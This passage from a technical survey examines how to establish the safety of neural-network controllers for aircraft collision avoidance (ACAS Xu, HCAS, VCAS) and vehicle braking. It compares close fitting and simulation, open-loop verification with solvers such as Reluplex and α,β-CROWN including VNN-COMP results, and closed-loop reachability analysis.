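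Yang and Sibai judged the accuracy of the labels by inspecting plots of the pendulum data, so they give no rate of mislabelling. Their method needs a threshold for turning the classifier's output into safe and unsafe labels. They set it between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the system, and found that a poor choice could sharply reduce performance. They recommend tuning it on validation data, which still requires a way to recognize failures.

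## The view that close fitting and testing are enough

Learning a known rule, such as one for collision avoidance, is an unusually favourable problem for a neural network because a program can compute the right answer for any state. Engineers can therefore add labels wherever the network errs and check its answers at any state they choose. By contrast, a network that recognizes pedestrians learns from photographs that people have labelled, and nobody can write down the function it should compute.

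Theory also supports this view. According to the *universal approximation theorem*, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a bounded region of inputs that includes its edges. The choice of advisory is not continuous, because it jumps from one advisory to the next, but a network that outputs a score for each advisory can reproduce the jump, since the advisory changes where two scores cross. Engineers can then run the finished network through millions of simulated encounters, far more than any aircraft will meet. On this view, a network that matches the rule almost everywhere and performs safely in all those encounters deserves the same trust as any other thoroughly tested component.

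How close the fit gets depends on what the loss penalizes.

### Choosing a loss

The simplest loss is the *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between the network's scores and the table's. It penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so a network with small errors can still choose the wrong advisory when two scores are close. Suppose the table gives "strong right" the best score, −2.0, and "weak right" the next best, −2.3. A network that outputs −2.2 and −2.1 is off by 0.2 on each score and recommends the weak turn. A network that outputs −1.8 and −2.5 has the same mean squared error but recommends the strong turn. Julian and colleagues report that such near-ties are common in the ACAS Xu table.

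The alternative is to treat the problem as classification. The training target becomes a *one-hot* list, with a one for the best advisory and zeros for the rest. A standard formula converts the network's outputs *z* into probabilities, and the *cross-entropy* loss depends on the probability given to the best advisory, *a*\*:

$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{z_{a'}}},\qquad \text{loss}=-\ln p_{a^*}$$

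The loss is 0.11 when the network gives the best advisory a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.1. This loss is well matched to the agreement rate. However, adding the same amount to every output doesn't change the loss, so the outputs no longer represent the table's scores.

ACAS X needs those scores when its sensors leave the state uncertain. Suppose there are two possible states. In the first, which has a weight of 60%, "clear of conflict" scores 1 point higher than "strong left". In the second, "strong left" scores 10 points higher. On a weighted average, "strong left" scores higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. One-hot targets omit the sizes of these differences, so a network trained on them could easily score "clear of conflict" higher.

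For the 2018 compression of ACAS Xu, Julian and colleagues wanted accurate scores and the right advisory. They kept the squared error but multiplied it by a constant wherever an error could change the choice, which happens when the network scores the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. Julian and Kochenderfer later added a linear term for HCAS and VCAS. If *e* is the network's score minus the table's, their loss for each advisory is

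$$\ell=\begin{cases}c\,(N-1)\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{best advisory, scored too low}\\ c\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{other advisory, scored too high}\\ e^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *N* is the number of advisories and *c* is 40. The factor *N* − 1 compensates for the fact that each state has only one best advisory and *N* − 1 others. Applied to the two networks above, with *N* = 5 and the other three scores exactly right, the loss separates them clearly.

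| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Score for strong right (table: −2.0) | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Score for weak right (table: −2.3) | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| Advisory chosen | Weak right | Strong right |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sum of asymmetric losses | 48.0 | 0.08 |

The first network's loss is 160 × 0.24 = 38.4 for strong right plus 40 × 0.24 = 9.6 for weak right, or 48.0 in total. Without the linear term, the total would be 8.0. The linear term matters most for small errors. At an error of 0.01, |*e*| is a hundred times *e*², so training keeps correcting errors that would barely contribute to a squared loss.

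Julian and colleagues' network reproduced the ACAS Xu table's turning advisories 72–74% of the time when trained with plain squared error, and 90–94% of the time when trained with the asymmetric loss.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

A 2016 conference paper by Julian, Lopez and others first proposed replacing the ACAS X tables with small networks. The 2018 work tried deeper networks and compared them with simpler methods. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9 points, about the standard deviation of the scores, so it did little better than predicting the average every time. Decision trees, which sort states by a series of threshold tests, chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states even at 100 MB. A network with six *hidden layers*, the layers between the inputs and the final layer, cut the typical error to 0.923 and the disagreement to 2.02%. It had about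 600,000 adjustable numbers and took four days to train.

This network fitted well but took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table, and a system facing up to 30 intruders needs hundreds of evaluations every second. Julian and colleagues first tried deleting the connections with the smallest weights. Deleting 60% of the connections doubled the errors and would still have saved too little time. They then divided the table by countdown and previous advisory and trained 45 networks of about 11,000 numbers each. Only one network runs for each state, which made the system 3% faster than the table.

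Plots of the small networks' advisories looked much like plots of the table's, but in a simulation of 10 million encounters, the networks had about 25% more NMACs than the table.

| Controller | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 2.70% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.846 | 4.75% |
| After removing a jump from the scores | 1.564 | 4.35% |
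| After also correcting the best advisory in the loss | 1.451 | 3.14% |

Part of the trouble was a jump in the table's scores. To stop the system ending an alert too early, the table lowered the score for "clear of conflict" whenever the aircraft's straight-line paths would bring them within 4,000 feet of each other. This penalty was at least 15 points far from the intruder, and it stopped abruptly at the edge of the region where it applied. A network computes a continuous function, so it fitted the jump poorly, and training it to fit the jump made its scores worse elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with an exact formula.

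The asymmetric loss also caused a problem by encouraging the networks to score the best advisory slightly too high and the others slightly too low. In use, ACAS Xu adjusts the scores before it picks an advisory, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too soon. Because of the skewed scores, these adjustments changed the choice less often than they should have. The remedy was to train with the advisory that was best after the adjustments.

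This history partly supports relying on close fitting and testing, because testing revealed the faults and better training largely removed them. It also shows that the agreement rate is a poor substitute for simulation, because a network could match the unadjusted table at every grid point and still respond wrongly to the adjustments.

### The German Aerospace Center study

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) systematically studied how closely networks can fit the HCAS and VCAS tables. Each of the 40 HCAS networks was trained on 53,792 grid points, and each of the nine VCAS networks on 4,053,465. The team tried networks with 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers and 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200 units per layer. They also compared training on the full list of scores with mean squared error against training on one-hot targets with cross-entropy.

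The study also varied the *activation function*, the nonlinear function applied to each unit's sum. Besides ReLU, it covered LeakyReLU, which multiplies a negative sum by a small constant instead of replacing it with zero, and GELU, which follows a smooth curve. These choices give 120 combinations. Because training starts from random weights, Christensen and colleagues trained each network five times per combination. Each run ended after 10,000 passes through the data, or sooner if 1,000 passes brought no improvement.

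Networks with three to five hidden layers performed best. Beyond 50 to 100 units per layer, extra width barely changed the median result but made results vary much more from run to run. ReLU gave the fewest errors, although earlier work on other problems had often favoured other activation functions. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU's hard cut-off suits a table whose advisories change in steps.

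In the VCAS comparison, training on one-hot targets instead of scores cut the median share of wrong grid points by at least a factor of ten, most consistently in the smaller networks. An earlier study of the same kind of system found score targets better, but it tried classification on only one network design. One-hot training suits HCAS and VCAS because they use only the winning advisory. The result doesn't apply directly to a full ACAS X, which needs the scores themselves.

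For the final systems they used one-hot targets and kept the best of the five runs for each network.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers and units per layer | 3 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 100 |
| Total training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Grid points still wrong, approximately | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Agreement reported by Julian and Kochenderfer in 2019 | 97.9% | 94.9% |

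The improvement since 2019 comes from several changes at once, including wider networks and different targets. The VCAS comparison is even less exact, because the 2019 networks handled only intruders in level flight.

Across the study's training runs, the median share of wrong grid points was ten to a hundred times lower for VCAS than for HCAS. Christensen and colleagues give two reasons. First, each VCAS network trains on about 75 times as many points per pass through the data. Second, two of the HCAS inputs are angles, the intruder's bearing and its relative heading. Bearings of −180° and 180° are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so the network has to learn separately that they call for the same advisory. The VCAS inputs are heights, vertical rates and a countdown, which do not wrap around. A simple remedy would be to give the network the sine and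 cosine of each angle, which Christensen and colleagues leave to future work.

In the final systems, however, the order is reversed, and HCAS is ahead by almost two percentage points. HCAS is also ahead in the 2019 figures. Christensen and colleagues do not reconcile this with their medians, but they do observe that the complexity of the advisories varies more among the VCAS networks. A few of those networks may fit badly, which would lower an average but hardly change a median. The claim that VCAS is easier to fit therefore holds for the typical training run but not for the finished system.

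Even a small error rate can matter for a controller that decides every second. If each encounter passed through 40 randomly chosen grid points, the HCAS networks would disagree with the table at least once in about 13% of encounters, and the VCAS networks in about 59%. These figures are not accident rates, because real encounters do not visit states at random and many disagreements are harmless. But an agreement rate near 100% is not enough to determine how often the network will depart from the table during an encounter.

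### When memorizing is enough

Christensen and colleagues used the whole grid for both training and testing. In most machine learning this would be a serious mistake, because the usual aim is *generalization*, which means doing well on new examples. A network can memorize its training examples without learning anything that applies to others, so researchers hold back some examples and test on those.

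Here the table is finite and completely known, and the task, which Christensen and colleagues call compression, is to store it in less space. Leaving entries out of training would only make the copy worse, so they want the network to overfit, which is normally a fault. The 97.77% for VCAS comes from checking every entry, so it is not an estimate from a sample.

This reasoning holds as long as the network receives only inputs from the grid. Christensen and colleagues ensure this by rounding each measured state to the nearest grid point before the network sees it. If the network received the measured values directly, most of its inputs would fall between the checked points, and the agreement rate would not apply to them.

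The braking rule for a car covers any distance and speed rather than a finite table of states, so the training states are a sample and the network has to generalize. A fair test needs states that were not used in training. A program can easily generate a million of these by drawing new distances and speeds and computing their labels from the formula. The test result is still an estimate, and it applies only to states drawn from the same ranges in the same proportions.

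### Networks trained on a universal formula

A network can also learn to imitate a formula whose output mathematicians have proved safe. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, consider vehicles whose motion depends linearly on the control *u*, such as a velocity or a steering rate. For these vehicles, a barrier function turns safety into a limit on the control of the form *A* + *B*·*u* < 0, where *A* and *B* depend on the state. Further obstacles, or the aim of reaching a destination, add more limits of the same form. The formula picks the control that minimizes

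$$J(u)=-\sum_{i}\frac{\|B_i\|^2+\|u\|^2}{2\,(A_i+B_i\cdot u)}$$

Each term grows without bound as the control approaches one of the limits. The minimum therefore satisfies them all, provided that some control does.

Take a point robot *d* metres from a wall, whose speed towards the wall in metres per second must stay below *d*. Then *A* = −*d* and *B* = 1, and the formula reduces to

$$u=d-\sqrt{d^2+1}$$

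At 2 metres this gives −0.24 m/s. The robot backs away slowly because the example gives it no destination. The limit is 2 m/s, so a network imitating the formula could output a speed up to 2.2 m/s above the formula's value without exceeding the limit.

Margins like this support close fitting, because a small enough error cannot cause a violation. But ruling out violations this way requires a bound on the largest error anywhere, and training reduces the average error, which can be low even when some errors are large. The margin also shrinks when several limits leave only a narrow range of safe controls.

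Mestres and colleagues trained their network on the numbers *A* and *B* instead of the state, so one network can work for any vehicle with the same number of controls and limits, or fewer. They also proved that all these numbers can be rescaled into a bounded range, so the training data only has to cover that range. For two controls and two limits, they used 25,113 random examples and found the minimum for each by numerical search.

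They say the trained network is not guaranteed to be close to the true controller or to respect the limits at every point. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a good enough network exists, but not that training will find it. The theorem also does not cover the very edge of the set of solvable problems, where the limits leave almost no room for a safe control.

The required network can also be impractically large. Mestres and colleagues cite a bound on the number of adjustable values that grows as the permitted error raised to the power −*Nm*, where *N* is the number of limits and *m* is the number of controls. With two of each, halving the error multiplies the bound by 16. With ten of each, it multiplies the bound by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Much smaller networks can work well in practice, but their accuracy then has to be measured.

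In simulation, the network used two controls to steer a point robot around three obstacles in every run shown, though the robot settled near its destination instead of exactly on it. For a ten-dimensional version with nine obstacles, Mestres and colleagues first retrained the last layer on 40,000 examples from that task. The simulated robot again avoided every obstacle in the runs shown.

A variant called HardNet adds a final step that moves the network's output to a control within the limits. In the smaller point-robot problem, it took 0.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.053 for the plain network and 1.72 for a conventional method that solves an optimization problem at each step. The added step makes the controller less smooth but guarantees that the limits hold. Because the guarantee comes from this step, it would hold even if the network fitted the formula badly.

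### What simulation can show

The agreement rate counts every grid point equally. Simulation samples each state as often as encounters lead to it and includes the effects of each advisory, so it more directly estimates the relevant risk, that an encounter ends in an NMAC.

Suppose *N* independent simulated encounters produce no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

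$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

One million encounters without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. Showing by this method that the rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion encounters without a failure. Drug-safety specialists use the same bound for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that there may still be a risk when no cases have been seen.

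The bound applies only to encounters like those in the simulator. If the simulator never produces a manoeuvring intruder, a million successes provide no evidence about manoeuvring intruders. The encounters also have to be independent, so a million slight variations on one approach provide much less evidence than a million independent encounters. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, they have a new controller and need to start counting again on fresh encounters.

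The ACAS Xu simulations did produce failures, so the bound doesn't apply to them. If every encounter counted equally, the NMAC rates that Julian and colleagues report for 10 million encounters would mean about 1,472 NMACs with the table and 1,451 with the final networks. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 54 between two independent sets of 10 million encounters. The result therefore supports the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table, but not that they are safer. The first set of 45 networks had about 374 more NMACs than the table, far too many to be due to chance. Millions of encounters are thus enough to compare controllers that fail about once in 10,000 encounters, but they reveal little about failures that are thousands of times rarer.

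Engineers can look for rare failures directly. Katz and colleagues describe *stress testing*, in which engineers vary vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances to create the worst situations they can. *Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning program to search for the most likely ways the system could fail, and it can find faults much sooner than random sampling. But a search that finds no failures may have missed some, so it does not provide a failure rate or guarantee safety.

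*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) surveys methods for road vehicles that treat each mile, trip or scenario as a trial with some chance of failure, and notes that they require a lot of driving. *Conservative Bayesian inference* can reduce the amount needed by combining test results with prior knowledge while guarding against optimism. For a network trained on a rule, its measured rate of agreement with the rule could form part of that prior knowledge, but someone would still have to justify how well that rate predicts collisions.

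A newer method draws more from each test by treating the result as evidence about similar situations too. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), a vehicle that passes every sampled test is certified, at a stated level of confidence, to avoid collision in a stated proportion of the situations where collision is avoidable. That confidence is only as reliable as the method's assumptions that a hidden failure becomes less likely as the vehicle passes more tests in similar situations and as the situation gets easier, and that the easiest situations carry no risk.

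The developers of these aircraft networks do not rely on fitting and simulation alone. Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that checking millions of states could not guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state, and proposed using mathematical proof to check the rest. Christensen and colleagues also consider statistical testing insufficient, and pair their networks with a table that corrects the known errors.

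## The view that the network's outputs should be proved over whole regions of input

Before a network controls a vehicle, supporters of open-loop verification want proofs that cover every input in a region, including those between tested points. One such proof might show that the network never commands acceleration when the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and is 40 to 50 metres from the obstacle.

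Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. Its outputs depend only on its inputs, so a proof about them needs no model of how the vehicle, the pilot or the intruder will move. Proofs are most useful when the network receives continuous measurements. If the system first rounds the measurements to grid points, as Christensen and colleagues' system does, a computer can check every input instead.

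### From a property to a query

An input-output property combines a region of inputs, usually a range for each input variable, with a condition on the outputs. A program called a *solver* looks for an input in the region for which the network's output violates the condition. If it finds one, it returns that input as a *counterexample*, which engineers can confirm by running the network on it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

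Queries can also compare a network's outputs for two inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new file format that allows this. For the car, such a query could be used to check whether the network ever accelerates at one distance but brakes at a longer one, at the same speed.

### Why ReLU units make the search hard

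Apart from its ReLU units, a network only multiplies and adds. A ReLU unit passes its sum on unchanged when the sum is positive and returns zero when it is negative. If every unit's sum keeps the same sign throughout the region, the whole network is linear there, and standard methods answer the query quickly.

The difficulty comes from undecided units, whose sums are positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others. The solver may have to consider both cases for each undecided unit, so each one doubles the number of combinations. Ten give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may end up solving a separate linear problem for every combination.

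### A braking example

In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needed more than 54.35 metres to accelerate safely. A network for this car should therefore never accelerate between 40 and 50 metres. Suppose it first rescales the distance *d*, and that its score for accelerating minus its score for braking is *m*:

$$x=\frac{d-45}{5},\qquad m=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-1.5$$

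The network accelerates only if *m* is at least zero, so the query is whether any distance from 40 to 50 metres gives *m* ≥ 0.

The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Here *x* lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1. Their sum is at most 2, and *m* is at most 0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because it allows both units to return 1 together, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

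Splitting the region at *x* = 0, or 45 metres, removes the problem.

| Distance | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(−*x*) | Upper bound on *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 m | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 40 to 45 m | 0 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| 45 to 50 m | 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

In both halves *m* is at most −0.5, so the network never accelerates anywhere in the range.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could, and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu. The solver extends the *simplex* method, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions by starting from trial values and adjusting them. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, corrects them as it goes, and splits a unit into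 its two cases only when necessary.

In the braking query, the two units output *p* and *q*, and a counterexample needs *p* + *q* to be at least 1.5. The solver might start with *x* = 0 and *p* = *q* = 0.75, which satisfies the linear conditions but breaks the ReLU rule, since both units should return 0 when *x* is 0. Raising *x* to 0.75 makes *p* correct, but *q* should then be 0, so *p* would have to be at least 1.5, above its maximum of 1. Other repairs lead to the same conflict, so the solver eventually splits the problem into cases by the sign of *x*. In each case, one output is 0 and the other is at most 1, so no counterexample exists.

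Delaying the split saves no work with two units, but in a large network the solver can often answer the query without splitting most of the units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls this *lazy* splitting and attributes part of the gain in scale to it. In the worst case, the number of combinations still grows exponentially.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

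The best-performing solvers today rely on *bound propagation*, which carries bounds through the network layer by layer. The range calculation in the braking example is its crudest form. Better versions keep track of how each unit depends on the input. When *x* is between −1 and 1, straight lines bound the two ReLUs from above:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le\frac{1-x}{2}$$

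Adding these cancels *x* and leaves a total of at most 1, so *m* is at most −0.5 and the proof needs no split. The solver α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, computes linear bounds of this kind for whole networks on graphics processors and adjusts their slopes to tighten them. Other solvers enclose the possible outputs in geometric shapes.

When the bounds are still too loose, *branch and bound* divides the problem, computes new bounds for each part, sets aside the parts it has proved, and divides the rest again. It can divide the input region, as in the braking example, or split the problem into the two cases of an undecided unit. Dividing the input region works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of five input ranges produces 32 boxes, but halving the ranges of all 3,072 values in a small colour image produces 2³⁰⁷².

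A *complete* method always reaches an answer if it has enough time. An *incomplete* method may stop and report "unknown", as bound propagation does when used alone. Either kind can be *sound*, meaning it never reports a proof of a false property. The first bound in the braking example came from a sound but incomplete method.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

The standard test for these solvers uses 45 networks from the ACAS Xu prototype, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine countdown values. Each network has five inputs, five outputs, and 300 ReLU units in six layers. The outputs are scores for the five possible advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. *Reluplex* supplied ten properties. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 property-network pairs, called *instances*.

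| Property | Situation | Required output | Proved in 2026 | Violated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 3 |
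| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 |

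The 47 violations are less serious than they may seem. Most concern property 2, where a network can rank "clear of conflict" last even though the intruder is distant and much slower. That would more likely cause a needless alert than a collision. The violations of properties 3 and 4 all come from the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the time until loss of vertical separation is longest. With that much time left, it may be right not to alert the pilot, so the fault may lie in the choice of property rather than in the network's training.

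### Competition results

When researchers first checked these properties, an instance took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per instance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three solvers answered all 186 instances within the limit. Three solvers also did so in 2026, but only α,β-CROWN did so in both years.

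| Solver | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | Did not enter | 186 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 |
| NNV | 110 | 177 |
| SobolBox | 161 | 157 |
| SuperSimple | Did not enter | 92 |

In 2026 the three leading solvers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, usually needed less than five seconds per instance. Two instances of property 2 were among the hardest. One took the solvers 12.9, 13.1 and 18.1 seconds respectively, and the other took 3.9, 25.4 and 8.1 seconds.

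SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It settled about half the instances, which gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second overall.

These results show that open-loop verification is practical for networks of this size with a few inputs. Proving a property now takes seconds on a rented machine, so the computation required is no longer a good reason to rely on sampling alone.

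### How far to trust a solver

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check, and solvers have bugs like other software. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 false properties whose counterexamples its designers had hidden from the usual search methods. The solvers NeuralSAT and CORA reported 12 and 18 of these properties, respectively, as proved. The competition's organizers hope eventually to require solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

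SobolBox is a useful comparison because it does not prove anything. It samples a network's inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has seen excludes a violation. On ACAS Xu in 2026, it made 115 reports that a property held, and the organizers penalized none of them. In 2025, however, they penalized it once on ACAS Xu. That year they also counted 403 of its answers as wrong on a benchmark of 1,080 properties of sentence classifiers, after allowing a tiny tolerance for rounding. Good results from sampling on one family of networks therefore do not show that it will do well on another.

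Rounding also affects genuine proofs. Many solvers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so an output very close to the boundary can fall on either side. In 2026 the competition gave full points for counterexamples that missed the forbidden outputs by no more than 0.0001, but didn't use them to overrule a proof. As a result, it accepted contradictory answers for at least one of the 50 instances in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, where α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34 and Vibecheck for finding violations in 17. The braking proof avoids this problem because its margin of 0.5 is far larger than any rounding error. If a network satisfied the same property by only a millionth, proving it would require a solver that accounts for rounding.

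### Limits of scale

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters each, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million. Some of those instances allowed only a single pixel to change. When little of the input can vary, most units are already known to be active or inactive, which makes verification easier.

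The Relusplitter benchmark shows the effect of undecided units by rewriting networks, some of them from ACAS Xu, so that they have more undecided units but compute the same function. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, whereas PyRAT, which had solved the whole ACAS Xu benchmark, solved 94.

Image networks are harder to verify when every pixel can change. Ladner and colleagues describe six classifiers trained to be easier to verify. No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its full range, but α,β-CROWN still left 2,994 of the 60,000 properties unresolved with 1,000 seconds for each. The competition selected 60 of these properties, including many of the hardest, and the best solver settled 38.

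For a controller that works from a camera, such as Toufighi's for a wheeled robot, the region is also hard to define. Engineers can easily specify all distances from 40 to 50 metres, but not all images of an obstacle at those distances. Another competition benchmark uses a second network to generate a picture of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The network under test then estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs, and the solver checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. In 2026 the best solvers settled 20 of 21 such instances, proving eight and finding violations in twelve. The proofs apply only to pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't cover any fog or glare that it wasn't trained to reproduce.

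### Bounding the probability of a violation

*Probabilistic verification* puts guaranteed limits on how likely a violation is, given a probability distribution over the inputs. It can therefore distinguish a network that fails at one input in a billion from one that fails at half of them, which a yes-or-no answer cannot do.

Suppose that a worse braking network has *m* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) − 0.8, and that all distances from 40 to 50 metres are equally likely. The network wrongly accelerates below 41 metres and above 49, which is 20% of the time. A solver can bound this percentage by dividing the range into pieces.

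| Distances | Result | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 41.25 to 48.75 m | Never accelerates | 75% |
| 40 to 40.625 m and 49.375 to 50 m | Always accelerates | 12.5% |
| The two strips between them | Undecided | 12.5% |

The probability of a violation is therefore between 12.5% and 25%, and dividing the undecided strips again would narrow this range. Unlike an estimate from random tests, these limits have no sampling error.

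*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) applies this idea to property 2 of the ACAS Xu benchmark. Its method left a smaller gap between the lower and upper limits than the earlier tool ProbStar did, in about the same time. A competing branch-and-bound method ran out of time on every network tested. All the methods set aside regions smaller than 10⁻⁵, which restricts how rare a violation they can rule out.

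The limits are only as meaningful as the chosen distribution. As with the agreement rate, a 1% chance of violating a property under that distribution does not mean a 1% chance of a collision, or even of a violation during an encounter.

### Whether properties add up to safety

The main objection to open-loop verification is that proving a few properties does not guarantee collision avoidance. The braking proof covers one speed and ten metres of road, so it would still hold for a network that accelerated into the obstacle from 39 metres. Likewise, a network could satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still turn towards the intruder in an encounter that none of them describes.

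Adding properties would fill some of the gaps, but safety also depends on the order of the advisories. In a head-on encounter, a left turn and a right turn may each be reasonable, but a network that alternated between them could keep the aircraft on its original course even though each advisory satisfied its property.

Supporters argue, with good reason, that engineers can address the problem of coverage by deriving properties from the rule, rather than picking them by hand, and checking them across the whole state space. For instance, they can compare each advisory with a straight-edged approximation of its safe region. Even a few properties can expose faults that sampling misses, and each counterexample gives engineers a specific case to investigate.

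The problem of sequence is harder to solve without a model of motion. One competition benchmark, cersyve, builds the vehicle's motion and its controller into the network that the solver examines. The solver then checks whether every state in a bounded space that the network marks as safe meets the safety limits and leads only to other states marked safe. Three solvers settled all 12 instances in 2026, proving six and finding violations in the other six. The same tools can thus support a much stronger claim, but the proof then relies on the model describing the vehicle accurately, an assumption that open-loop verification avoids.

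## The view that the network must be checked together with the vehicle's motion

Supporters of closed-loop verification accept the need for a model of motion because a network's output affects safety only through the movement that follows. A check of the network alone would count a wrong advisory as an error even if it did no harm. For example, if VCAS mistakenly tells a pilot to climb when the intruder is still half a minute away, the aircraft rises about 6 feet in the first second, and the next advisory can correct the mistake.

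A series of advisories can also fail even when each one is reasonable, as Julian and Kochenderfer found when they assumed that the pilot responds up to three seconds late. When an intruder is just above, the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb and passes above the intruder. The network then advises a climb, which suits the new position, but the pilot may only now be starting the descent, so the aircraft stay close together.

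### Forward reachability

The *reachable set* contains all the states a system can get to from a given set of starting states. *Forward reachability* computes this set one step at a time and checks it for collisions. Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 algorithm uses this method.

1. **Divide the states into cells.** Cut the state space into small boxes, and collect every cell in which an encounter can begin.
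2. **Bound the advisories.** For each collected cell, use an open-loop solver to find every advisory that the network can issue somewhere inside it.
3. **Move the cell.** For each of those advisories, compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later, given limits on acceleration or turn rate.
4. **Collect the next cells.** Every cell that overlaps one of these regions joins the next reachable set, along with the cells at the edge of sensor range where a new intruder could appear.
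5. **Repeat.** Stop when the set includes an NMAC or no longer changes.

If *A*(*c*) is the set of advisories possible in cell *c*, and *R*(*c*, *a*) is the region that cell *c* can move to under advisory *a*, the main step is

$$\mathcal R_{t+1}=\{\,c' : c' \text{ overlaps } R(c,a) \text{ for some } c\in\mathcal R_t \text{ and } a\in A(c)\,\}$$

If the set stops changing without ever including a near mid-air collision, the proof covers all later times, provided the aircraft move as the model assumes.

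Suppose that in one VCAS cell, a level intruder is 150 to 160 feet above the ownship, which is descending at 0 to 2 feet per second. The network can only advise a descent in this cell, and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s². One second later, the intruder is 156.1 to 168.1 feet above the ownship, which is now descending at 12.2 to 14.2 feet per second. If the cells are 10 feet high, this region overlaps the cell from 150 to 160 feet and the one from 160 to 170. The algorithm marks all of both cells as reachable, so a 10-foot band becomes a 20-foot band, although the true positions span only 12 feet.

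### Over-approximation and false alarms

This growth is called *over-approximation*. The computed set contains every state that the aircraft can reach, along with some that they can't. If the larger set contains no NMAC, the true set contains none either. But an NMAC in the larger set may be one that no real encounter could produce, so the method can prove that a system is safe but not that it is unsafe.

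The way the algorithm treats the network adds further error. When a cell straddles the boundary between two advisories, the algorithm assumes that the network could issue either one anywhere in the cell. If the two are strong left and strong right, the analysis must allow for an aircraft that keeps switching between them, even if the network would never issue that sequence.

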